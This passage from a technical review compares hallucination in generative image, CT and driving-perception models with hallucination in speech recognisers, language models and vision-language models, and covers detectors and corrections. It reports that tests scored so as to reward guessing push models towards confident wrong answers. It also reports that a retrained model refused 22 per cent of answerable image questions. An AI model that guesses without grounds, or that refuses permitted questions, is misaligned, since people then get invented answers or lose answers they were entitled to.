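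*Samsung could follow Pixel's Pro Zoom with new AI-powered Zoom enhancer* (Simons and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes code found in Samsung's Gallery app for a tool that seems to generate detail on remote servers. Samsung had not announced the tool and may never release it.

The closest match to substitution comes from PhoneArena's *In 2026, Samsung, Google, and Apple need to do this*, in which a writer recalls photographing a fridge in a shop window at 100x zoom and getting a sharp picture with a different handle. If the phone replaced an unusual handle with a common one, this would be substitution on a small scale. This case is also the hardest to check, because the writer does not name the phone and the comparison rests on what he saw in the window. Overall, the evidence shows that generative zoom hallucinates, but substitution is only suspected.

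### People and vehicles on the screen

Invented detail does more harm when someone uses the picture to identify a person. Android Authority shows eight versions of one person from the same diffusion upscaler. They differ in the eyes, eyebrows, hairline and facial structure, so at most one can be fully correct. A user who sees only one version cannot tell that the model could just as easily have produced another.

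A mask makes the problem worse because it hides a large block of the face. The mismatched models that Jia and colleagues tested also failed on this kind of gap. If an investigator used a model to remove the mask, the result could fit the visible eyes and forehead and still closely resemble an innocent person. Generating several versions would reveal some of the uncertainty, but features that appeared in every version might still come from the model's prior.

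Missing information may also explain why a stranger appeared in an edited photograph. TechRadar's *iOS 27's Spatial Reframing tool hallucinates a complete stranger in photo* reports that an Apple editing tool added an unknown man to a Reddit user's picture, and links the error to an extreme change of perspective. Changing the viewpoint can expose areas that the camera never recorded, which the tool has to generate. The tool added a person who was not there, but the report does not establish that anything in the original photograph was unfamiliar to the model.

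The displays in cars with driver assistance need to be interpreted differently. If a screen showed the horse and cart as a lorry, the detector would probably have mislabelled it, and the display would then have drawn its standard picture of a lorry. Footage of the road and the screen together could prove that a vehicle or pedestrian on the display was false, but finding the cause would require the car's internal records. Likewise, there is no reason to blame substitution for sudden braking on a clear road unless an investigation traces the braking to a false object.

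### What case reports leave out

Case reports don't measure how often an error occurs, because nobody counts the pictures that came out correctly. Twenty warped logos could come from a hundred photographs or a hundred million. Attempts to repeat the moon test don't give a rate either, because the testers used different settings and some stopped after one or two tries.

Outsiders also can't tell which inputs were unfamiliar to the model. Google has not said whether its zoom model trained on Pepsi signs, and the fridge in the shop window may have been a common type. An experimenter therefore cannot tell whether an error came from unfamiliarity or from distance, blur or poor light. Makers can also change the software between tests. After its own attempt, Tom's Guide suggested that Samsung might already have switched off the moon processing, which would make the original result impossible to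 repeat.

Public reports are a biased sample. People share strange or funny pictures, so published examples probably exaggerate how often a phone produces something absurd. Clean, plausible errors are underreported, because few users compare a photograph with the object or a scan with the paper. By Kriesel's account, the bug in the Xerox machines was eight years old when he found it, and resellers estimated that hundreds of thousands of devices were affected.

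## Comparison with hallucination in language, speech and vision-language models

Language models, speech recognisers and vision-language models also produce fluent content that their input does not support, which researchers also call hallucination. To judge whether these errors have the same cause as a perception model drawing a van in place of a cart, it helps to ask whether the input was unfamiliar, whether the output was a common pattern in the training data, whether the input contained the right answer, and whether training rewarded guessing.

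The answer to the first three questions is yes for a sharp photograph of the horse and cart, redrawn as a van and a pedestrian. The fourth is less obvious, but Hansen and Wang trained their tokenizer to restore hidden patches. A plausible guess usually scored better than an empty patch, and the tokenizer had no way to mark a patch as unknown.

### Stock phrases from recordings without speech

Whisper is OpenAI's speech recogniser. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran its large-v3 version on 301,317 recordings that contained no speech, including sounds of animals and machines, artificial noise and silence. They left out music because they could not be sure which songs had vocals. The correct transcript of each recording is empty, so any words in the output are hallucinations.

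Whisper returned text for 40.3 per cent of the recordings. "Thank you" made up about 25 per cent of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another 10 per cent. The ten most common outputs accounted for over half. These ten also include "subtitles by the amara org community", which reads like a credit line from an online video. The researchers trace such phrases to Whisper's training on video transcripts. But about a third of the hallucinations were texts that appeared only once in the experiment.

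The sound had limited influence on which phrase Whisper produced. In a second experiment, the researchers cut or extended 200 recordings to fixed lengths. Whisper returned text for 52 per cent of the one-second versions, 12 per cent of the ten-second versions and 62 per cent of the thirty-second versions. The text it returned matched the text from the original recording less than a third of the time. If Whisper's output were the phrase nearest to the sound, different lengths of the same recording would probably agree more often. Animal noises are a partial exception, since they often produced words such as "woof", which are wrong as transcripts of speech but may describe the sound fairly.

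Whisper used stock phrases more often when the added audio was silence than when it was other sounds. When the researchers added silence to clear speech, they detected hallucinations in 17.1 per cent of the files, and 67.5 per cent of these contained a phrase from their list of common hallucinations. With other sounds, they detected hallucinations in 21.1 per cent of the files, but only 21.6 per cent of these contained a listed phrase. Most of the rest were loops, in which Whisper repeated its own earlier words. This roughly fits Bayes' rule, under which the prior matters more when the data contain less information. However, the researchers could detect only loops and listed phrases in this experiment, so they would have missed any other invented text.

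Silence may be familiar to Whisper, since online videos contain plenty of it. If some training videos had the caption "thanks for watching" over stretches of only music or silence, Whisper would have learned to match familiar inputs with the wrong text. In that case, correcting the captions would help more than collecting a wider range of sounds.

The rate also depends heavily on the recordings. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) report that large-v3 hallucinated on 86.88 per cent of their non-speech test set, more than twice the rate that Barański and colleagues found for the same version. The much smaller Whisper small did better, at 72.63 per cent. Both papers concern Whisper, so they cannot show how other speech recognisers behave.

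Hallucinations are much rarer in recordings of people talking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who found unsupported content in about 1 per cent of Whisper's transcriptions. About 38 per cent of those cases included potentially harmful or misleading statements. The rate of hallucination was higher for recordings with long pauses or little vocal activity, which again suggests that missing information plays a part. However, the frequency of stock phrases such as "thank you" in video captions does not explain why Whisper invents harmful statements.

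### Answers about images that nobody sent

Vision-language models can describe images they were never given. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them to models without any picture or any hint that one was missing. All the models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details in over 60 per cent of cases on average. Adding instructions of the kind testers commonly use raised the rate to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models.

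The researchers call this a *mirage*, meaning that the model invents the input itself. They distinguish it from hallucination, which they define as adding false details to a real input or task. Under the broader definition used for generative perception models, a mirage is a hallucination produced without any input scene.

Mirages about medical images tended to be alarming. The researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times about each of five types of missing medical image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases together outnumbered them, and the common diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. Most people's skin photographs show nothing so serious, so the diagnoses do not seem to reflect how common diseases are in the population. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) argues that images enter training collections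 because they show something noteworthy. If so, the mirages reflect how often each condition appears in the training data, much as the number of false tumours in Cohen and colleagues' brain scans followed the share of tumours in the training collection. Neither paper compares the diagnoses with Gemini-3-Pro's training data, so this remains a plausible guess.

### How much of the score comes from the image

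Models can also do well on image tests without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks and found that they kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average when the images were missing. Some of this accuracy is luck, because one of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 70 per cent with the scans could score 50 per cent by guessing at random, which is 71 per cent of its original score.

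Luck does not fully explain the scores without images, though. The MicroVQA benchmark has five options per question, so random guessing would score about 20 per cent. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5 per cent with the images and 43.8 per cent without them, while Gemini-3-Pro scored 68.8 per cent with them and 32.1 per cent without. Gemini-3-Pro's gain from the images was therefore larger than its score without them, which doesn't fit the paper's statement that the opposite held for every model and benchmark. The figures may come from separate runs.

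The researchers also produced cleaned benchmarks by removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the images. This removed 77 per cent of MicroVQA, but three models guessing independently at random would have removed 49 per cent. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent with the images, worse than random guessing. The cleaning seems to have favoured questions that mislead the models, as well as questions that need an image. In a similar count by Ahmed and colleagues, at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered correctly without an image on 61 per cent of the multiple-choice questions, but five models guessing at random would have reached about 70 per cent.

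In a stronger demonstration, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Because it could not process images, it must have relied on regularities in the questions and answers.

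A driving benchmark could have the same weakness. If the answer to questions about traffic lights were usually "red", a model could score well without using the camera, then fail when the light turned green. The error would look like faulty perception, although the model might not have used the image at all.

When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the comparison. They suggest that models have two ways of operating and use more of the hidden patterns in a question when they proceed as if an image were present. They acknowledge that this explanation is an inference. The instruction to guess may instead have led the model to choose its answers less carefully.

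### Blank and mismatched pictures

Later studies replaced the missing image with a black or unrelated one. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models on questions from ten fields. They paired each question with its proper image, another image from the same field, an image from a different field and a black image. Their mirage rate counts mistaken answers as a share of all four types of pair, so it cannot exceed 75 per cent. Multiplying it by four-thirds gives the rate for the blank and wrong images alone:

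| Model | Published rate | Rate for blank and wrong images | Published rate when asked to classify the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.3% | 76% | 11.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.9% | 92% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 97% | 17.7% |

It is somewhat unclear which model versions the researchers tested, because the paper's table of answer quality lists Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 instead of the newer models from the same companies.

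The scoring also exaggerates the problem. For the ordinary questions, a second model judged only whether the answer expressed uncertainty, so a model that ignored the question and accurately described the wrong picture would still count as having produced a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues also gave their judge a description of the picture. With blank and wrong images, they found a mirage rate of 45 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, compared with 98 per cent calculated from the earlier study, though other details of the tests may also have differed. Two people who checked a sample of the answers found that even the stricter judge counted too many mirages.

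The last column of the table shows that the rate fell sharply for all three models when the prompt asked them to classify the image as well as answer. The models could often detect that the picture was wrong, but they did not act on this when asked an ordinary question. In Hansen and Wang's maze study, by contrast, if the encoder left the true walls out of the code, no later instruction could recover them.

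*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) reports that models do abstain when the image or text evidence is absent, but have more difficulty with degraded or contradictory evidence, which they try to reconcile. Even so, they rarely abstained under ordinary instructions. On one set of questions made unanswerable by masking, blurring or rewriting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 1.2 per cent and GPT-5 on 4.9 per cent. When the prompt warned of consequences for wrong answers, these figures rose to 41.7 and 37.2 per cent. The warning lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 1 percentage point for Claude and by 6.5 points for GPT-5. So part of the problem is that models answer by default, although both models still answered most of the unanswerable questions after the warning.

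### Why training permits mirages

Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation in two steps. The first compares two ideal models, one that uses the image and one that ignores it and relies on the question. Their training losses differ by

I(answer; image | question)

This is the *conditional mutual information*, the amount of information the image adds about the answer beyond what the question provides. If "yes" is the right answer to 90 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions, the image can add at most 0.47 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common. The more predictable the answers, the less training rewards a model for using the image.

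The second step concerns inputs that never occur in training. If every training question comes with its proper image, the training loss does not depend on what the model does with a missing or wrong one. The researchers suppose that the model then fills the gap with images that usually accompany such a question:

probability of an answer without the image = sum over possible images of (probability of the image given the question × probability of the answer given that image and the question)

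For example, if 80 per cent of training images for a question about fractures showed a broken rib, the model would probably report a broken rib. This is Bayes' rule with no data to update the prior. The researchers assume that the formula describes the model's behaviour but do not prove it, and the formula does not require the model to form an internal picture.

They tested the role of training data by retraining Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different mixtures of examples. The table gives the percentage of answers that the judge counted as mirages.

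| Examples used for retraining | Black image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 |
| Proper images only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 |
| Proper and black images | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Proper images, with refusals of unanswerable questions | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 |
| Proper, black and both kinds of wrong image | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 |

The first row shows that the original model used pictures, because a plainly unrelated picture led to far fewer mirages than a black one. Retraining on proper images alone made the model answer almost every time. Adding black images removed mirages for black images but hardly affected those for wrong images. Training the model to refuse some questions about proper images did not help much either. It needed examples of the specific kinds of faulty input it would face, which resembles Hansen and Wang's finding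 that exposure to new scenery improved reconstruction.

The retrained model also refused 22 per cent of questions about proper images, up from 1.6 per cent. The same procedure produced its training and test inputs, so the table cannot show how it would handle an unforeseen fault, such as a camera frame from the wrong day.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, propose that mirages come in two kinds. In the first, the model represents a false image internally and answers from it. In the second, it relies on patterns in the text and forms no image. Only the first kind closely resembles the error of a generative perception model.

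To look for evidence, they trained small classifiers to recognise mirage-like answers from a model's internal signals. One model's classifier, which used the difference between the signals for two versions of a question, was right 97.4 per cent of the time on VQA-RAD but only 71.0 per cent on MedXpertQA, another medical benchmark. VQA-RAD's short questions reveal little about the scan, while on the other benchmarks models can get more of the answers from patterns in the text. The researchers suggest that false internal images are therefore more common on VQA-RAD.

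They found no such signal in the part of the model that encodes images, which suggests that the error arises later, where the language model combines picture and text. They describe the two kinds as a hypothesis and leave causal tests to future work. They also had to label an answer as mirage-like if it resembled the answer the model gave without the image, so a correct answer based on the image could be mislabeled by coincidence.

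### Extra legs that models fail to count

In those tests the image was missing, blank or irrelevant. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) instead describes tests with images that contain the answer but contradict common knowledge. In one experiment, five models had to count the legs of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They were right 2.12 per cent of the time overall and 1.01 per cent for birds. Models also did badly on most of the paper's other tasks, including those with altered logos and flags.

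The paper attributes these errors to memorised knowledge: birds normally have two legs, so a model answers "two" without properly examining the picture. Poor visual perception alone is unlikely to explain such low scores, because a model that picked at random from two, three, four and five would be right a quarter of the time. Thin legs may still have contributed, as the paper suggests for birds.

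This is the closest error to substitution in text-producing models. The animal is unfamiliar, the picture shows its legs, and the answer appears to follow a very common pattern. But the model returns a number instead of a picture, so the error could arise in two places. The encoder may lose the extra leg, as Hansen and Wang's encoder apparently lost the true walls, or the language model may receive information about the leg and not use it. Asking the model to mark the position of every leg would help distinguish these possibilities. If it marked three legs on a bird and still answered "two", the error would lie in producing the answer rather than in perception.

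Models can also name an absent object because it usually appears in that type of scene, as LLaVA did with fire hydrants on American streets. The street was ordinary, so this error shows that the prior can influence the output even when the input is familiar.

### False facts in language models

A language model has to answer factual questions from its training, since it has no scene to reconstruct. Two related papers explain why this will sometimes fail.

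In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider arbitrary facts, which no general rule could predict, such as the birthday of someone who is not famous. They assume that no single fact is very probable and that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements are true. They show that the probability of generating a false fact is then close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data.

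The link comes from the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the number of things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. If 200 of 1,000 factual statements in a text concern facts mentioned only once, about 20 per cent of further statements from the same source should contain new facts. A calibrated model trained on the text must therefore assign about 20 per cent of its probability to facts that are not in it. Most of the possible new statements are false, and the model cannot distinguish them from the true ones.

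The argument applies even if the training data contain no errors. It gives no statistical reason to expect errors about facts that appear more than once, such as references to published books, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. Its conclusion also applies only to calibrated models. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would never state a false fact, but it would be a poor model of ordinary text.

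Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the explanation to what happens after this initial training. They first argue that a model which cannot distinguish true statements from false ones will generate some false ones. They then argue that hallucination persists because the usual tests reward guessing. Suppose a test awards 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, so guessing always beats abstaining. If a wrong answer lost 4 points, guessing would beat abstaining only when the chance of being right was above 80 per cent. They therefore want existing benchmarks to change their scoring, and consider extra hallucination tests less useful.

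Better scoring may only help a model that can tell when it lacks the answer, and the results for images support this concern. When Madhusudhan and colleagues added a warning about wrong answers, models abstained more often but still answered most of the unanswerable questions. General practice at refusing also failed to prepare Ahmed and colleagues' model for wrong images. These experiments suggest that a change in scoring would need to come with training examples from which the model could learn when to abstain, though they don't refute the claim that scoring encourages guessing.

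Later training also affects what a language model says when it doesn't know the answer. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) examines *finetuning*, in which developers train an existing model further on selected examples. Some of those examples involve facts the model had not already learned. The paper finds that the model's false answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses in these unfamiliar examples. If those responses were confident biographies, for example, the model would tend to write a confident biography of anyone it did not recognise, but if they were "I don't know", it would tend to say that instead.

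This is similar to the constant output that Kang and colleagues found in image classifiers. In both cases, an unfamiliar input produces a default set by training. The default is a type of response and need not be the training example nearest to the question. Developers can change the default, much as Kang and colleagues made "abstain" the default for their image test.

A language model can mistake a rare subject for a more common one even when the question contains the evidence needed to tell them apart. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) sets out a formal model of this error. Suppose a question fits a little-known chemist 20 times better than a film star with the same name, but the film star appears 1,000 times as often in the training data. Multiplying fit by frequency favours the film star by 50 to 1. The calculation is the same as for the common van and the rare cart.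 The error can occur even if the chemist appears in the training data, provided the film star is much more common.

### Which errors share a cause

The table compares these cases with the maze in Hansen and Wang's study. Several answers are judgements, because the researchers did not test every point.

| Case | Unfamiliar input? | Output a common training pattern? | Answer in the input? | Training rewarded guessing? |
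|---|---|---|---|---|
| New maze redrawn with known walls | Yes | Yes, in the published example | Yes | Yes, by hiding patches |
| Animal with an extra leg | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Whisper on recordings without speech | Unclear | Often | Yes, since nobody speaks | Possibly, through wrong captions |
| Question without its image | Yes, for training with images | Probably | No, but the gap is detectable | Yes |
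| Film star in place of a chemist | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Fact seen once or never | Often | In form only | No | Yes |
| Wrong fact about a familiar subject | No | Sometimes | Usually not | Yes |

The example of the animal with an extra leg probably involves the same mechanism as substitution, if models do answer with the usual number of legs. The film star example involves part of that mechanism, because a frequent pattern overrides evidence in the input, but the input need not be unfamiliar.

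Mirages are more like the craters that a phone drew on a blurred moon than like the cart, because the model lacks the information it needs and fills the gap from its prior. Training on a wider range of ordinary pictures would not help, because no training can teach a model what a missing X-ray shows. The most it can learn is to report that the X-ray is missing. Whisper's stock phrases also come from its prior, but missing information explains them less well. A recording of a waterfall contains enough information to show that nobody is speaking, so Whisper could in principle return an empty transcript every time.

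Guessing an obscure birthday is less like substitution. The model produces a familiar kind of answer, a date, but the question contains no birthday for that date to replace. Mode interpolation, which produced the hands with extra fingers, also involves no scene that the output could misrepresent, and its results are unlike anything in the training data.

A language model's wrong answer about a familiar subject may have only the name "hallucination" in common with a perception model's output of an object that is not there. If a language model gives the wrong year for a famous treaty, the treaty, the question and the correct year may all be common in its training data. The input is then in-distribution, and adding unusual questions to the training data would not correct the year.

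## Tests of detection and correction

If training causes a perception model to redraw a horse and cart as a van, the model's output should differ from the camera frame, and the model should assign the frame a low probability. Weakening the prior should also restore part of the horse in the output. Engineers have built detectors and corrections based on these predictions, so how well they work also tests whether training is the cause.

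### Comparing the output with the input

A common type of detector uses an autoencoder trained only on familiar images. A program passes each new image x through the autoencoder to get a reconstruction x̂, then calculates

‖x − x̂‖²

and raises an alarm if the result is above a threshold set on familiar images. In the two-cell world, the generator that draws (z, z) turns (4, 0) into (2, 2), a squared error of 8, while every training scene has an error of zero. The detector works here because the model substitutes.

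Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show how such a detector can fail, using an example very similar to the two-cell world. Their training points all lie on the line where both coordinates are equal. The point (1000, 1000) is far from any of them but on the same line, so the network copies it exactly. They prove more generally that a linear autoencoder whose code has d numbers learns the flat d-dimensional surface that best fits the training data, and reproduces every point on that surface. The surface has no edges, so an anomaly on it can be any distance from the training data and still have zero error. They report the same behaviour in non-linear networks, both far outside the training data and in the gaps between clusters.

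When the detector misses an unfamiliar image because the autoencoder copied it accurately, the model has not replaced anything with a familiar object. These misses are counterexamples to the claim that unfamiliar content always becomes familiar. They would be a problem for a factory using this autoencoder to find faulty parts, but a vehicle would benefit from the accurate copy. A low average error across a whole frame is weaker evidence that nothing was replaced, because a small false object barely changes the average. Comparing the frame patch by patch would help reveal such an object.

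Some proposed repairs make it harder for an autoencoder to copy unfamiliar inputs accurately. One adds a memory module. Bouman and Heskes say this can limit the copying of anomalies but severely reduces reconstruction quality. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) describes training meant to produce larger reconstruction errors for images that are less probable under the training data. Such repairs suit inspection systems, whose users want to know that something is odd. They could harm a system that passes the reconstruction to a planner, because they make the model more likely to reconstruct unfamiliar things incorrectly.

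*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) says the conditions under which these detectors are reliable are still not understood well enough. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for systems that learn by trial and error, warns against reading the reconstruction error as the probability that an input is abnormal. It also includes a detector that trains several predictors on resampled data and measures how much their outputs disagree. Disagreement could reveal a substitution if one predictor predicted a van and another a tractor, but probably not if training had biased them all towards vans.

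### X-rays of unfamiliar digits

A camera supplies a complete picture to compare with the output, but a CT scanner supplies only X-ray readings. Demircan-Tureyen, Lucka and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Exploring Out-of-distribution Detection for Sparse-view Computed Tomography with Diffusion Models*, adapted the comparison to scans with few X-ray angles. They trained each diffusion model on a single handwritten digit and tested it on simulated scans of that digit and of similar-looking ones. For each scan, their program follows four steps:

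1. It turns the readings into a rough picture using filtered backprojection, a standard formula that involves no training.
2. It adds noise to the picture at 12 different strengths. The diffusion model cleans each copy, and a correction pulls it towards the readings along the way.
3. It calculates the readings that each cleaned picture would have produced and compares them with the real ones.
4. It measures how far each error is above or below the average for familiar images, in standard deviations, and averages the 12 results.

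The program uses several noise strengths because no single one suits every image. With very little noise, the model can copy almost anything, and with too much, it redraws even familiar digits.

The table gives the AUROC for telling unfamiliar digits from familiar ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| Training digit | Unfamiliar digit | 9–18 angles | 9–18 angles, weighted | 4–6 angles | 4–6 angles, weighted |
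|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The unweighted detector worked well for most pairs but had trouble detecting 7s when the model had trained on 4s. With 18 angles, the model reconstructed the 7s almost as well as the 4s, so there was little error to detect. With fewer angles, the reconstructions of 7s got worse and the detector found them more easily. This fits the competition between prior and measurement seen in other reconstruction tests, since the measurements kept the unfamiliar digit accurate until they became too sparse. The 9s, by contrast, became harder to detect with fewer angles, perhaps because they look so much like 4s that a few angles aren't enough to distinguish them.

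The detector failed worst with the model trained on 7s, usually rating unfamiliar 1s as more normal than real 7s when there were 9 to 18 angles. Demircan-Tureyen and colleagues suggest that the readings were informative enough to overcome the prior.

They also ran the model without the correction towards the readings, which leaves the prior in full control. This generally made detection worse, with an AUROC of 0.59 for 3s against 8s at 9 to 18 angles, because the model now redrew familiar digits inaccurately too. Their weighted detector combines both versions:

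score = (1 − w) × error with the correction + w × error without it

The weight w grows as the readings move away from those of the average training image. This fixed the problem with the 1s but caused more false alarms on other digits, since an oddly written 8 is also far from the average 8. All the tests used small images of digits, so they provide little evidence about how often the method would fail on patients.

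### Unfamiliar images that models rate as probable

The other obvious signal is the probability that a generative model assigns to an image. If the prior makes a cart improbable because the training data had no carts, the model should assign a low probability to unfamiliar images.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found the reverse. They trained Glow, an invertible network that calculates an exact likelihood for any picture, on two image collections. The table gives their results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

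| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Pictures of clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

Each photograph contains 3,072 colour values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. On average, the model therefore assigned the house numbers a likelihood about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of new photographs of the kind it had trained on. Two other types of generative model had the same problem. A model trained on house numbers, however, assigned the photographs a lower likelihood than the house numbers.

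Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the house numbers "sit inside" the collection of photographs. Both collections have about the same average brightness, but the house numbers vary less, with a variance 11 to 21 per cent lower in the three colour channels. For a simplified version of Glow, they derive this approximation, shown here for a single colour value:

difference in average log-likelihood ≈ ½ × curvature × (variance of unfamiliar images − variance of training images)

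The curvature is negative because the likelihood falls away from its peak, and the variance difference is negative too. Their product is positive, so the unfamiliar images get the higher likelihood.

The likelihood here is a density at a single point, but the probability of a kind of picture also depends on how many such pictures there are. Suppose a picture has 1,000 independent pixels, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A blank picture of zeros has the highest density, about e⁵⁰⁰ times that of a typical picture. But the model would almost never generate anything close to it, because far more pictures have pixels that vary. Nalisnick and colleagues found that blank images had the highest likelihood in Glow of any they tested, at 0.589 bits, and that making photographs greyer raised their likelihood.

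This complicates the account based on Bayes' rule, because a search for the single most probable picture might favour one plainer than any real street over one showing the most common vehicle. However, the experiment compared whole collections with different amounts of variation, so it does not show how a model would rate a cart against a van in the same lane.

Averaging the likelihoods of five models made almost no difference. Nalisnick and colleagues describe two fixes from other groups that seem more promising. One trains several models and uses a score that accounts for their disagreement. The other shows the model unfamiliar images during training, much like the detector retraining tried in driving. Because plain likelihoods failed, many researchers also turned to reconstruction-based methods such as the one for CT.

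### Replacing the unfamiliar on purpose

Substitution can also be deliberate. In *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) wanted a small robot car to avoid collisions in a building it had never seen. A network that predicts collisions is unreliable on unfamiliar images, so the researchers first translated each image into familiar ones.

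Their autoencoder compresses a camera frame of 6,912 values into 32 numbers. It returns a range of possible codes for each frame, and the program draws samples from that range and decodes them into several familiar-looking pictures. A second network predicts the time to collision for each picture. The car asks a human for help if

μ − βσ < 2 seconds

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread of the predictions, and β sets how cautious the car is. With μ = 4 seconds and β = 2, a spread of 0.5 gives 3 seconds and the car drives on. A spread of 1.5 gives 1 second, so the car asks for help.

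If the substitution account is right, the decoded pictures should look like the training building. They do in the paper's examples, where floors change colour or lose their shine while doors and obstacles mostly stay in place. McAllister and colleagues expected this, arguing that the encoder filters out features that varied little during training and the decoder fills them in from the training data. They also mapped the codes and found that those for images from the new building were usually rare in training but seldom absent from it. The decoder could therefore turn them into reasonable, familiar pictures. The map compresses 32 dimensions into two, so it is only rough support.

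The main test used 29,138 short movements recorded in the new building. The researchers assumed that a human would always prevent the crash when asked. The table gives the percentage of crashes averted when the car drove itself 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the time.

| Method | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several predictors | 89.6 | 81.7 | 65.2 |
| Several predictors, with projection | 91.4 | 83.0 | 64.0 |
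| Predictor with random dropout | 82.0 | 74.9 | 56.8 |
| Predictor with random dropout, with projection | 88.9 | 79.1 | 56.6 |
| Single predictor | 85.3 | 73.9 | 50.7 |
| Single predictor, with projection | 87.5 | 76.1 | 50.8 |
| Likelihood alone | 23.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 |

Projection onto familiar images improved every predictor by about 2 to 7 percentage points when the car requested help often. At 90 per cent autonomy, the benefit disappeared and the best method became slightly worse. In a simulation with unfamiliar traffic cones, however, projection helped most when the car drove itself more of the time. Predictions in the simulation also became less certain when a cone came into view, as the designers had hoped.

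Asking for help whenever the image had a low likelihood averted less than a quarter of the crashes, whereas stopping at random half the time should avert roughly half. This may be because the image just before a car hits a wall shows little except a plain surface, which Nalisnick and colleagues' results suggest would get a high likelihood. McAllister and colleagues did not test that explanation, but they found that the likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped considerably.

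Projection is useful when the original scene and its familiar replacement call for the same action. Swapping a shiny floor for a carpet is harmless if the car only needs to know where the walls are. Swapping a cart for a van may be acceptable for deciding whether to brake, but it could mislead a planner that has to predict how the vehicle will move. McAllister and colleagues give the example of a car that interprets a foreign traffic sign meaning "stop" as "go". To reduce this risk, they use several replacements instead of a single best guess.

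If some replacements showed a van in the lane and others showed no obstacle, the predictions would disagree and the car would signal for help. If all of them showed an empty lane, σ would be small and the car would drive into the cart. The spread comes from an encoder trained only on familiar images, and the researchers acknowledge that it may behave unpredictably on unfamiliar ones.

### Changing the prior during reconstruction

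A correction can also intervene while a diffusion model is making the picture. If false details come from the prior, changing only the prior's step should reduce them, especially where the measurement is weak. Jin and colleagues tested this with their robust prior update, which they added to DPS, the method that drew facial features on a cat in Séguy and Rodet's tests. At each denoising step, the program:

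1. Finds the change that the prior would make to the current picture.
2. Moves a short distance in the opposite direction to reach a nearby test picture.
3. Finds the change that the prior would make to the test picture.
4. Applies that change to the original picture instead of the usual one.
5. Corrects the result towards the measurement with the same rule as before.

They tested this on 1,000 face photographs for each task. The table compares the results with standard DPS. FID measures how closely the statistics of a set of pictures match those of real ones, and lower is better. For the last column, three people compared both reconstructions with the true photograph, and a preference required a majority.

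| Task | PSNR, standard | PSNR, robust | FID, standard | FID, robust | Preferred robust / standard / neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a hidden square | 19.72 | 20.40 | 45.44 | 50.35 | 102 / 10 / 888 |
| Removing Gaussian blur | 17.71 | 17.84 | 33.54 | 36.61 | 25 / 4 / 971 |
| Removing motion blur | 18.56 | 18.69 | 35.90 | 39.05 | 23 / 5 / 972 |

The hidden square covered about a quarter of the picture. The update reduced the squared error there by about 14 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the blurred faces. This supports the idea that the prior does the most harm where the measurement provides the least information. The paper's headline figure is that readers preferred the robust version in 91 per cent of cases, but this excludes the 888 of the 1,000 faces for which readers had no majority preference.

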